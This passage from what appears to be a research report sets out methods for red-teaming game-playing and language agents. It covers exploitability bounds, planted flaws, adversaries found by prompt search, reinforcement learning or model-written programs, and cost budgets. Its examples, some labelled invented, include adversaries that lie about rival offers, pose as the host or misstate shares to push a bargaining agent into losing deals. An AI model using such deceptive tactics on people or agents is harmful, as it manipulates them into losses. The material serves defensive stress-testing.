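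Calculating exploitability exactly can also reveal mistakes that don't show up in ordinary matches. Li and colleagues had a language model write parts of a game-playing program, then calculated the program's exploitability. In Leduc poker, exploitability was 0.91 when the program used a standard method to guess the opponent's hidden card, and 1.21 when it used a model-written method that inferred the card from the opponent's actions. The second figure was higher because a worst-case opponent can choose actions that mislead the program.

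### Local best response in poker

Full-size poker is too large for an exact calculation. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, presented a quick substitute called local best response. At every decision, the adversary does three things:

1. It uses the target's known strategy to update the odds of each hand the target might hold.
2. It estimates the value of each available move, assuming that both players only check or call for the rest of the hand.
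3. It makes the move with the highest estimate.

Suppose the pot holds 10 chips and the adversary considers a bet of 10. Given its strategy, the target folds half of its possible hands. The adversary's hand beats 30% of the hands that call and 40% of those that fold. Checking is worth 0.35 × 10 = 3.5 chips. Betting is worth

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 10) = 4.5 chips

so the adversary bets. It may still be wrong about the later rounds, since the target could raise or bet then. The estimates are only a guide to play, however. The adversary's actual winnings come from complete hands, so apart from sampling error they are a valid lower bound on what a best response would win.

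In 2016, Lisý and Bowling used this simple adversary to test existing poker bots, including those that finished second and third in that year's Annual Computer Poker Competition. All were more exploitable than a player who folds every hand. Such a player loses half a big blind in one seat and a whole one in the other, an average of 0.75 per hand. Bots that simplified the game by treating similar hands as identical lost more than 3 big blinds per hand. Bots that avoided this simplification could consider only a few bet sizes, which an opponent could also exploit heavily.

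Local best response can also return a useless bound. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Regularized Policy Gradient with Learned Mixtures of Gaussians*, trained a poker bot that played about as well as Slumbot, the winner of the 2018 competition. Local best response scored −1,622.7 against it, with a margin of 158.9. If the unit is thousandths of a big blind per hand, as in their match results, the adversary lost about 1.6 big blinds per hand. It would have lost less than half as much by folding every time. Exploitability can't be negative, so we learn nothing from this result about the bot's worst case. The same paper reports negative estimates in a version of Colonel Blotto, the troop-dividing game, and explains that its trained best response gives only a lower bound.

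Timbers and colleagues note that local best response sometimes wins more when it may only fold or call than when it may also bet. The extra moves can only reduce the class gap, so the search gap must have grown by more than the class gap shrank. This happened because the crude estimates led the adversary into bad bets. A tester who gives an adversary more tools or more kinds of messages should therefore keep the narrower version as a candidate.

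Local best response also needs the probabilities of the target's actions with every hand it could hold, and Lisý and Bowling require the bot to supply them within minutes. For a language agent, the tester can estimate them by resending the same transcript with each possible hand in the target's private instructions. With 100 replies per hand, this takes 300 replies per decision in Leduc, which has three ranks. In Texas hold'em, the target could hold any of 1,225 hands before the shared cards appear, so each decision takes 122,500 replies.

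### The share of the possible gain

Raw winnings make adversaries hard to compare across targets, because some targets have much more to lose. Where the ceiling is known, a better measure is

share recovered = (U(σ̂, τ) − v) / ((max over all σ of U(σ, τ)) − v)

where v is the value of the game. The share is 1 for a best response and 0 for an adversary that earns no more than v. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, use this ratio with v = 0, since they average over both seats. They trained a poker agent to recognize and exploit flawed opponents from a record of earlier hands in the same session. They wrote the opponents themselves, used some in training and kept others for testing. One raises 95% of the time, for example, and another folds 95% of the time when it can.

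The table compares the agent's average winnings per hand with the average ceiling, and the percentages are ratios of these averages. The percentages are correct only if "chips" and "big blinds" mean the same unit in the paper, which uses both labels for the same results.

| Opponents | Average ceiling | AlphaExploitem | Equilibrium play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, used in training | 0.41 | 0.38 (94%) | 0.08 (19%) |
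| Kuhn, new | 0.20 | 0.10 (49%) | 0.04 (19%) |
| Leduc, used in training | 1.53 | 1.10 (72%) | 0.41 (27%) |
| Leduc, new | 1.92 | 1.16 (60%) | 0.53 (28%) |

Murgoci and colleagues conclude that the agent exploits new opponents as well as familiar ones, but in Leduc its share of the possible winnings fell from 72% against familiar opponents to 60% against new ones. It won slightly more from the new opponents, but the most it could have won from them was also higher. Equilibrium play won little of what was possible against either group. It broke even against one aggressive Kuhn player from whom a best response would win 0.25 per hand.

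An adversary built for one target should recover more than AlphaExploitem, which first has to identify its opponent. The ceiling also has to match what the adversary can observe. One of the new Kuhn opponents switches every 50 hands between an aggressive style, with a ceiling of 0.25, and constant folding, with a ceiling of 1. The paper lists this opponent's ceiling as 0.333, but a player who always knew the current style could average 0.625.

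The ratio is of little use for a nearly perfect target. Murgoci and colleagues leave out an opponent with a ceiling of 0.001, since its ratio would be mostly noise. For such a target, the tester should report the gain in the game's own units.

### Planting weaknesses in a language agent

No one can calculate the ceiling for a language agent in a bargaining game with free text, but a tester can plant a weakness of known size and see how much of it each method recovers. The procedure is:

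1. Choose a version of the target for which the adversary's best payoff without the flaw is known, or at least well measured. Call this payoff U₀.
2. Plant a flaw, and work out the payoff U₁ of an adversary that exploits it fully.
3. Run each method with its normal budget and access, without revealing the flaw.
4. Score the resulting adversary on held-out episodes, and calculate (U(σ̂, τ) − U₀)/(U₁ − U₀).
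5. Repeat with several search seeds and with flaws that differ in size and trigger. Include runs without a flaw as a control.

The most reliable way to plant the flaw is to put it in a program that sits between the language model and the game and makes the final decision to accept or refuse. The tester can then work out the ceiling from the program's rules. Writing the flaw into the target's prompt or training it into the weights is more realistic, but the model may not follow it every time, so the tester has to measure U₁ by playing a hand-written exploit. A method can then recover more than 100% if it finds a better exploit.

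In the split of 100, each side has a cost of 30. The language model writes the target's messages, and a program makes the target's decisions. Without a planted flaw, the program demands 50 units and refuses anything less, so the adversary can earn at most 50 − 30 = 20. Each planted flaw makes the program accept 25 units under one condition. The adversary then keeps 75 and earns 45, which is 25 more than it could earn without the flaw, while the target loses 5. The table shows invented results for three flaws, each with a different condition and planted in a separate copy of the target.

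| The target accepts 25 units | Prompt search | Reinforcement learning | Program without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the last turn | 42.5 (90%) | 45 (100%) | 45 (100%) |
| After three identical offers | 35 (60%) | 45 (100%) | 45 (100%) |
| After a claim about a rival offer | 40 (80%) | 20 (0%) | 20 (0%) |

In the bottom row, the trained adversary and the program both miss all 25 units. The program can't make any claim, so its shortfall is a class gap, and more revisions won't help. The trained adversary could have written the sentence but never did during training, so its shortfall is a search gap, which the tester could fix by starting from a model whose instructions suggest such claims. A single average over the three flaws would be 77% for the prompt search and 67% for each of the other methods, and would hide that the methods fail on different flaws.

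A failure on a planted flaw is more informative than a success. If a method misses a planted flaw worth 25 units in most runs, then finding no flaw of that kind in the real target is very weak evidence that none exists. A success shows only that the method can find flaws like the planted one, and even that takes many trials to establish. Ten successes in ten runs are consistent with a true success rate of 74%, since 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05.

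Natural weaknesses may be harder to find than planted ones. The tester can describe a planted flaw in one sentence, and a language model that proposes strategies in sentences is well placed to guess it. Natural weaknesses can be much stranger. The blocker that won by lying on the ground exploited one that few testers would have thought to plant. A planted flaw also tends to have a clear trigger and a large payoff, whereas exploiting a natural one may take several steps that earn nothing on their own. If the same language model suggests the flaws and builds the adversary, the method may do well simply because the model produces the same ideas in both roles.

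Tuning can inflate the results further. A tester who adjusts a method until it finds every planted flaw has fitted it to those flaws, and should report the share recovered on a separate set. AlphaExploitem's lower shares against new opponents suggest how much a result can drop, even though the same researchers wrote both sets of opponents. A more varied test would use flaws planted by people who don't know how the adversary works, or older versions of the target with weaknesses that real opponents have already found.

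### When the measured gain falls

Developers often repeat an adversarial test while they improve an agent, hoping to see the measured gain fall. The measured gain is the best possible gain minus the shortfall, so it can fall because the agent has become harder to exploit or because the adversary has become worse at finding the agent's remaining weaknesses.

*Beyond Reasoning* reports how much trained opponents won from Solly, a Liar's Poker agent. In the three-player game, each player holds three digits and bids on how often a digit appears across all hands. For each seat, the researchers trained a separate small network for one million steps against two frozen copies of Solly. Three copies of Solly average zero, so any positive average is a gain, and winning every round with a successful bid would earn 2 per round. The trained opponents earned about 1.0 per round against a version of Solly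 trained for 10,000 steps and about 0.25 against versions trained for much longer.

*Beyond Reasoning* calls these figures lower bounds and notes that an optimal opponent might find better exploits. The researchers also tried hidden layers four times as large, with larger training batches, and got no higher score, so they conclude that the original network's size wasn't the limit. This result is evidence against a large class gap due to network size, but it is much weaker evidence about the search gap, because both networks used the same learning method and could have missed the same strategies.

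Solly became a strong player, which makes a real improvement more plausible. But in the two-player version, where it was roughly level with elite human players over 100 hands, a trained opponent still won an average of 12 units per 100 hands from it. The researchers could test further by taking an opponent that had already beaten an earlier copy and training it against the latest copy for several times as long. They could also plant a known flaw in the latest copy. If the usual training no longer found it, at least part of the decline from 1.0 to 0.25 could be due to weaker adversaries.

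Timbers and colleagues trained their own version of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing itself and simulates possible continuations before each move, to play Go. Their adversary learned to beat this target however many simulations it used, but training took significantly longer when the target used more. A tester with a fixed training budget could therefore have measured a gain that fell to zero as the simulations increased, even though the target remained beatable.

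The exploit depended on how the game ended. The adversary kept playing until the board was almost full, and then both players passed. AlphaZero evaluated its position as winning, but the software counted stones that human players would have removed as dead, so the adversary won. In one case, a longer search lowered AlphaZero's estimate of its position from a certain win to 0.23, and it passed anyway. AlphaZero lost under the rules the software applied, though a tester might classify this as a flaw in how the agent handles scoring rather than in its play.

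### Attacking a repaired target

An adversary's episodes can help a developer repair the target. Wang and colleagues selected the most damaging ones, such as those in which the target accepted a loss, and had the target summarize its recurring mistakes as a short list of rules. They added the rules to its prompt and ran it against the same adversary again. In the split of 100, all six targets went from an average loss to a gain of between 1.55 and 9.3 units, with GPT-OSS-120B going from −25 to 7.

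The old adversary was optimized for the old target, so its failure against the new one gives only a loose bound on the worst case. When the repaired GPT-OSS-120B averages 7, the old adversary can average at most 40 − 7 = 33. But if the new rules refuse any share below the cost of 30 and accept anything above it, a new adversary could offer 31 units and earn 39, leaving the target with 1 after its cost. The repair would still be worthwhile because the target would no longer lose money, but the improvement would be smaller than the gain measured against the old adversary.

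Wang and colleagues say they have preliminary evidence that the repaired targets held up well against newly optimized adversaries in most settings, while a minority still needed further rounds of attack and repair. They describe this only briefly, so it isn't clear how much the new adversaries earned in either group.

Earlier work on Go gives a reason for caution. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained adversaries against KataGo, a program far stronger than any human. The strongest attack is called cyclic because it uses groups of stones that form a ring. A later version of the adversary could beat KataGo even when it examined up to 10 million positions per move. One of the researchers learned the attack and, without a computer's help, used it to beat several superhuman programs, so the weakness wasn't specific to one program or one adversary.

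KataGo's developers responded by training the program against the attack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defenses: training on hand-constructed positions, alternating between training new adversaries and training the program against them, and changing the network's architecture. Some defenses stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained adversaries. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the cyclic attack.

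Tseng and colleagues regard Go as a favorable case for defense, because the programs are extremely strong and the setting is narrow. A language agent that negotiates in free text faces many more possible attacks, which makes repair harder. However, a developer can state a general rule in the agent's prompt, such as checking every offer against its own cost. Such a rule may cover more variations than extra training positions did in Go, but only a new search for attacks can show whether it does.

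To test a repair, the tester should first play the old adversary as a quick check, then run new searches with at least the original budget. Some searches should start from the old adversary, since a variation of a known attack may well beat the repaired agent. Others should start from scratch, because the old adversary may draw the search toward a tactic that no longer works. The fair comparison is between the best adversary found against the old target and the best found against the new one, with the same reference value for both.

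### Signs that a bound is loose

The clearest sign that a search fell short of the worst case is an adversary that earns less than a simple strategy would. In a zero-sum game, a best response earns at least the value of the game, so a score clearly below that proves that the search failed. In the split of 100, an adversary that refuses every deal earns zero, and one that always proposes an even split may earn about 20. The tester should play such simple strategies against the agent before the search.

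A better result from another method or seed is strong evidence that an adversary falls short of the worst case. If one adversary earns 52 and another earns 40 from the same target, the second falls short by at least 12, apart from sampling error. When both come from the same class, the whole 12 is a search gap. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence that the shortfall is small, because the runs can all miss the same weakness. For instance, if five prompt searches use a model that never proposes a certain lie, all five will miss a weakness to that lie.

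A budget curve shows how the gain changes with search size. The tester runs several independent searches at each of a few budgets, such as 3,000, 6,000, 12,000 and 24,000 target replies, and scores the winner of each search on held-out episodes. Plotting the best search score so far from a single run would mislead, because that score can never fall and luck inflates it. If the held-out gain is still rising at the largest budget, a larger search would probably find a larger gain, and the tester should say so in the report.

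A flat curve proves much less, because the search may have missed a better idea by chance. Suppose each new candidate has a probability p of containing a better idea, independently of the others. The chance that N candidates all miss it is (1 − p)^N. With p = 1%, a search misses it 55% of the time with 60 candidates and 5% of the time with 300. Sixty candidates without an improvement are therefore consistent with a p of almost 5%.

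The calculation also doesn't measure how much a missed idea would add. The next improvement might add 1 unit or 25, and only the rules of the game limit it. Most candidates in a real search are variations on earlier ones rather than independent, so the chance of missing a very different strategy is higher than calculated. In reinforcement learning, the gain can stay flat for a long time and then rise suddenly. Exploitation of GPT-5 nano began after about 150 steps, so a tester who stopped after 100 would have seen none.

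The effort needed to find an exploit is still worth reporting. Timbers and colleagues note that a chess agent with one obscure losing line and an agent that always resigns are equally exploitable in the strict sense, because a best response beats both every time. They suggest also measuring an agent's strength by how much training an adversary needs. An attacker with a limited budget would care about this difference, but the figure applies only to one method, and a person who already knows the losing line needs no training.

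### When an upper bound is possible

The rules of a game sometimes show how far the measured gain can be from the worst case. In the joint project, for example, the adversary's average against GPT-OSS-120B reached the maximum of 70. That upper bound is useful here only because the measured average, which is a lower bound on the worst case, comes close to it.

A developer can also create an upper bound by limiting what the target can do. Suppose a program checks every deal in the split of 100 and blocks any that would leave the target with less than its cost of 30, whether the target is accepting the deal or offering it. No message can then make the target lose money, and the adversary can earn at most 40. Both limits follow from the program's code and the rules of the game, provided the adversary can't tamper with the program or change the cost it uses. The target could still settle for a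 surplus of 1.

In a very small game, the tester can measure the target's whole strategy. Suppose an agent plays a single round of matching pennies for a stake of 1, always with the same prompt and no messages, and picks heads in 520 of 1,000 test replies. The 95% interval for its true rate of heads is about 49% to 55%. An opponent that bets on the more likely side earns, on average, the difference between the rates of heads and tails, which is at most 0.10 per round within that interval. This bound, like Foster's for a fully informed opponent, covers every strategy an opponent could use.

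Sampling the target's replies at every decision point quickly becomes impractical as the game grows. Suppose a bargaining game has no messages, the adversary may offer any multiple of 10 from 0 to 100, and the target can only accept or refuse. If the adversary has two offers, the target has 11 + 121 = 132 possible decision points, and sampling 100 replies at each takes 13,200 queries. With five offers, there are 177,155 points and the total is 17.7 million queries. The upper bound also needs an error margin that holds at all of these points at once, because the best response will favor points where the estimate happens to overstate the adversary's payoff. If the adversary can add a free-text message to each offer, there are too many decision points to sample, and the tester has only a lower bound from the search and whatever upper bound the rules or a guard program provide.

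## Comparing cost and coverage, and choosing a method

In a game with free text, the quality of a lower bound depends on the search that produced it, so a tester needs to know what each method can find on a given budget. No published study appears to have run prompt search, reinforcement learning and model-written strategies against the same frozen language agent in a strategic game at equal budgets, so any ranking of the three is provisional.

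The closest comparisons come from research on prompt injection, and their results conflict. *Learning to Inject* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning beat evolutionary search when both used the same models and number of queries. In *AutoDojo* (2026), attackers trained with reinforcement learning improved with larger budgets, but a generator driven by a language model remained the strongest against eight defenses. *AutoPI* (2026) compares attackers at equal compute and ranks a trained attacker first, but does not report the resources used to train it.

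### The three methods side by side

The reply counts below are for the split of 100, the bargaining game in which each side has a cost of 30. The labor entries are rough judgments.

| | Prompt search | Reinforcement learning | Model-written programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target replies | Up to 6,000 | 16,000 to 48,000 | 1,100 to 22,000 |
| Adversary compute | A model call on every turn | Up to dozens of GPU hours per run | A model call per program, almost nothing during play |
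| Set-up labor | Low: a seed instruction and the game software | High: training code, reward checks and monitoring | Medium: a programming interface, a sandbox and a way to handle messages |
| Access needed | Messages and payoffs | Messages and payoffs, at high volume | Messages and payoffs, plus transcripts of earlier play |
| Readability of the exploit | Readable instruction, but the model decides how to apply it | Only through transcripts | Readable code, though its comments can mislead |
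| Reuse against other targets | Cheap to try, little evidence | Mixed | Often poor |
| Typical blind spots | Tactics the model doesn't propose or won't carry out | Tactics that never occur early in training | Weaknesses to persuasion, and behavior missing from the transcripts |

The evidence on reuse comes from studies with different aims. *Digital Red Queen* (2026) had a language model write programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to disable each other inside a simulated computer. A program evolved to beat one human-written opponent beat or tied only 27.9% of all 294 opponents on average. The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained did better with unfamiliar sellers, including hostile ones. However, an adversary trained only for its payoff against one target may transfer less well.

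Even so, a tester should keep every adversary that worked. In the split of 100, replaying 20 saved adversaries against a new agent for 20 episodes each takes at most 2,000 target replies, a third as many as a full prompt search.

### Cost in target replies

Target replies are the best common unit because all three methods need them. Kubíček and colleagues similarly counted interactions with the game when they compared game-playing algorithms that train in very different ways, and they reported running time separately. A tester should likewise report the adversary's own compute alongside the target replies.

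The published settings specify the number of candidates or training steps, but not always the number of episodes. The calculation below assumes that every prompt or program plays 20 episodes and that the target replies five times in each.

- For prompt search, Wang and colleagues' limit of 60 instructions comes to 6,000 replies.
- For reinforcement learning, the calculation takes Piche and colleagues' batch size of 64 to mean 64 games per step. The 50 to 150 steps they needed before exploitation began then come to between 64 × 5 × 50 = 16,000 and 64 × 5 × 150 = 48,000 replies in the split of 100.
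- For model-written programs, Hennes and colleagues ran 20 iterations with up to ten refinements each. An iteration therefore produces at most 11 programs, which need 11 × 20 × 5 = 1,100 replies. All 20 iterations would produce 220 programs and need 22,000.

One iteration may be enough for a single target, though a tester could use extra iterations as independent attempts.

### Cost in money

The conversion to money uses round, assumed prices rather than any provider's list prices, so a tester should substitute current ones. The assumptions are:

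- A target reply uses 1,500 input tokens and 500 output tokens, including reasoning. At $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, it costs $0.003 + $0.005 = $0.008.
- In a prompt search, the adversary's replies cost as much as the target's. The cost of writing the variants is small enough to ignore.
- Writing a program uses 10,000 input tokens and 8,000 output tokens at the same prices, or $0.10.
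- An H100 graphics processor costs $2.50 per hour, and a training run takes 56 hours, as in Trust-and-Split. This probably overstates the cost of 50 steps in a shorter game.

| Method | Target replies | Target fees | Adversary cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs, one iteration | 1,100 | $9 | $1 | $10 |
| Prompt search | 6,000 | $48 | $48 | $96 |
| Programs, 20 iterations | 22,000 | $176 | $22 | $198 |
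| Reinforcement learning, 50 steps | 16,000 | $128 | $140 | $268 |
| Reinforcement learning, 150 steps | 48,000 | $384 | $140 | $524 |

Piche and colleagues paid about $300 to train against GPT-5 nano, which allows a rough check on the assumed price of 0.8 cents per target reply. Their run used at least 192,000 target replies, so each cost at most 0.16 cents. That is a fifth of the assumed price, which seems plausible for such a small model.

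The length of the target's reasoning affects the price more than anything else. If each reply used 5,000 output tokens instead of 500, it would cost 5.3 cents, and the target fees for a prompt search would rise from $48 to $318.

### Counting distinct weaknesses

The highest payoff measures how much a target can lose, but a developer also wants to know how many separate problems need fixing, and counting messages gives the wrong number. Wang and colleagues grouped messages by wording and found 21 groups across four games. In the auction, all three groups were used to get the target to bid less. In the joint project, five of the six were used to get the target to contribute more, and the other was ordinary negotiation. Those eight exploitative groups may reflect only two bad decisions, bidding too little and contributing too much.

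A better count starts from the target's decisions:

1. For each successful adversary, find the target decision that produced the gain, such as accepting a share below cost.
2. Group adversaries that change the same decision, whatever their wording.
3. Block the decision behind the largest gain with a small program that overrides the target at that point and nowhere else.
4. Replay the remaining adversaries on new episodes. Count another weakness only if an adversary's lower confidence limit is still above what an ordinary opponent earns from the blocked target.
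5. Block that decision too, and repeat until no adversary pays.

The table shows invented results for four adversaries in the split of 100, where an ordinary opponent earns 20.

| What the adversary does | No block | Losing deals blocked | Disclosure also blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstates which share is whose, and the target accepts 5 units | 65 | 0 | 0 |
| Poses as the host, and the target accepts 10 units | 60 | 0 | 0 |
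| Waits until the last turn, then offers 35 units | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Asks for the target's lowest acceptable share, then offers it | 33 | 33 | 20 |

The four adversaries reveal three weaknesses. The top two both depend on the target accepting a loss, so one block stops both. The adversary that asks the target for its lowest acceptable share no longer profits once the target can't disclose it, but the one that waits until the last turn still earns 35. The target loses money when the adversary's surplus exceeds 40, but 40 would be a poor reference value for counting weaknesses. Once losing deals are blocked, no adversary can earn more than that, so the other two weaknesses would never be counted.

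An adversary that fails after a block may only be demanding too much, so the tester should give each blocked adversary a short new search. If the adversary then succeeds again, this counts as another weakness, because a developer who had blocked only losing deals would still have to fix it.

The count also depends on how broad the blocks are. A program that refuses every deal would stop all four adversaries and reduce the count to one, so the tester should publish the blocks along with the count. A rule in the target's prompt is a less reliable block, since the model may not follow it. After Wang and colleagues added such rules in the auction, the adversary no longer earned 25 or more in any episode. But it could earn 24 by winning with a bid of 6, so the target might still have been bidding too low.

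### Why one tactic takes over

A search for the highest payoff has no reason to keep two tactics. Suppose one tactic earns 60 from the target and another earns 45, and the adversary uses the better one with probability p. Its average payoff is

60p + 45(1 − p) = 45 + 15p

which is highest at p = 1. Reinforcement learning therefore shifts probability toward the first tactic until the second disappears. In a prompt search that keeps four instructions, variations on the first tactic can fill all four places. The lower bound doesn't suffer, but the tester may never learn about the weakness worth 45.

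A diversity reward changes this calculation. One common choice adds λ times the entropy of the adversary's choices, a measure of how evenly it spreads them. The best probability then becomes

p = 1/(1 + exp(−15/λ))

With λ = 15, the adversary uses the better tactic 73% of the time and averages 56 units per episode, which is 4 fewer than it would average using only that tactic. With λ = 5, it uses the better tactic 95% of the time. Piche and colleagues set their entropy reward to zero when they trained against GPT-OSS-120B, so the reward did not help preserve a second tactic.

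Rewarding entropy over words is a poor way to encourage coverage, because an adversary can earn the reward by rephrasing the same lie. A more useful reward would give a bonus when the target makes a decision that lowers its payoff and isn't yet on the list of known weaknesses. The tester should use this reward only during the search and calculate the final score from payoffs alone.

Separate populations are another way to protect weaker tactics. In AlphaEvolve, the evolutionary system that Hennes and colleagues used, a program that scores 45 doesn't have to compete with one that scores 60 in another group. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026) uses a single population and selects programs for both performance and diversity, but it returns only the program with the highest payoff at the end of each search. A tester who wants coverage should save the best program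 from every group.

Dividing the population into groups leaves fewer instructions for each. In a search of 60 instructions, four groups get 15 each, which may be too few to develop any tactic fully. Blocking a known weakness and searching again avoids this problem, but each new search requires thousands of replies.

Using several adversary models can also improve coverage. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), Jain, Hartmann and Li found that pooling three models uncovered up to 2.4 times as many unique successes as the best single model.

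### A sequence for a limited budget

Unless target replies are very cheap, a tester should start with model-written programs, then run a prompt search, and then use reinforcement learning to improve the best result. Programs come first because each one costs little and tests a stated hypothesis about the target. Their episodes also show how the target reacts to unusual play, which helps the tester write instructions for the prompt search.

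Evidence for running a prompt search before reinforcement learning comes from single-agent tasks. *GEPA* (2025) compares reinforcement learning that used 24,000 rollouts (attempts at a task) with a prompt optimizer that reads transcripts. The prompt optimizer did better on five of six tasks and used up to 35 times fewer rollouts. It used most of these to choose between candidate prompts. On four of the tasks, it needed only 6 to 179 training rollouts to match reinforcement learning's best validation score. The saving could be smaller in games, where the agent faces an opponent.

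Small searches also fail against many opponents that larger ones can beat. In *Digital Red Queen*, a single program written by the model beat an average of 1.7% of the human-written opponents, and sampling eight programs raised this to 22.1%. After 1,000 rounds of evolution against each opponent, the model's programs beat 89.1%. A search of that length against a language agent would take 100,000 replies from the target, assuming one new program per round and 100 replies per program.

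Suppose a company wants to test a bargaining agent in the split of 100 and can afford 30,000 target replies, or $240 at the assumed price. It could divide them as follows:

| Stage | Replies | Target fees | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five simple scripts, such as always offering an even split | 500 | $4 | After 20 episodes each |
| Two independent sets of 11 programs | 2,200 | $18 | After five revisions in a row without an improvement |
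| Two prompt searches with different adversary models | 7,500 | $60 | After two rounds without an improvement on replayed episodes |
| Reinforcement learning from the best find | 16,000 | $128 | After 50 steps |
| Choosing among four finalists | 1,000 | $8 | After 50 episodes each |
| Held-out score for the winner | 1,000 | $8 | After 200 episodes |
| Counting distinct weaknesses | 1,800 | $14 | When no adversary pays after the blocks |

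Each prompt search uses 3,750 replies instead of 6,000 because only the better half of the variants in each round are run for all 20 episodes. Under the earlier assumptions, the adversary's own compute adds about $230, mostly for the graphics processor.

Before starting reinforcement learning, the company should check how often the best find succeeds when the model it plans to train carries it out. At a success rate of 2%, only about 15% of eight-game groups provide a training signal, but at 10% the share is 57%, so 10% is a reasonable minimum for going ahead. Below that, the company could instead use the 16,000 replies for four more prompt searches with other models or starting instructions. If the best find is a program, the company can write the program's plan into the adversary's instruction or first train the model on the program's episodes.

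Fifty training steps is a short run, so a flat reward curve at that point would be weak evidence about the target. If the curve is still rising, the company should either run more steps or report that the search stopped early.

Reinforcement learning isn't worth starting if a prompt search already earns the most the rules allow, as it did from GPT-OSS-120B in the joint project, because training can't improve the bound. A tester who only wants to know whether the target loses money can also stop once the lower confidence limit on fresh episodes is above 40.

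All the finalists, including the adversary as it was before reinforcement learning, should play under the same rules. The company then reports the winner's held-out gain as its lower bound, whichever method produced it.

The report should also give the compute used in every stage that led to the winner. *P^2O* (2026), which combines prompt evolution with reinforcement learning on math problems, does this. Its prompt evolution used the equivalent of two extra attempts per problem, so the paper compares six attempts plus prompt evolution with eight attempts without it. In the bargaining example, the total for the trained adversary would have been up to 26,200 replies, including the 16,000 used in training.

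### When to change the order

If the target is an open-weight model on the tester's own hardware, the tester may pay little for replies beyond electricity, though they still take time. The tester can then start reinforcement learning right away, running several seeds alongside the cheaper searches. A warm start is still useful in games where the adversary rarely succeeds by chance, but the tester can also train some runs from scratch, which are less likely to settle on the tactic the prompt search already found.

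Reinforcement learning is also the method to try first when the game has only structured actions, such as bids or cards, and target replies are cheap. The adversary can then be a small network instead of a language model. *Beyond Reasoning* trained each of its networks for one million steps. If every step required one reply from a hosted language agent at 0.8 cents, training a single network would cost $8,000. When the target is expensive, model-written programs should still come first. In a very small game, the tester can skip the search and calculate a best response from the target's measured move probabilities.

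Very long games favor programs even more. In rock-paper-scissors, testing 11 programs for two 1,000-throw matches each takes 22,000 replies, or $176 at the assumed price. A prompt search with 60 instructions would take 120,000 replies and would also have to call the adversary's model on every throw. A single reinforcement learning step with 64 matches would take 64,000 replies. But Hennes and colleagues caution that their method may not extend to games such as Stratego, where the model would have to fit a very large game state and complex opponent strategies into its context.
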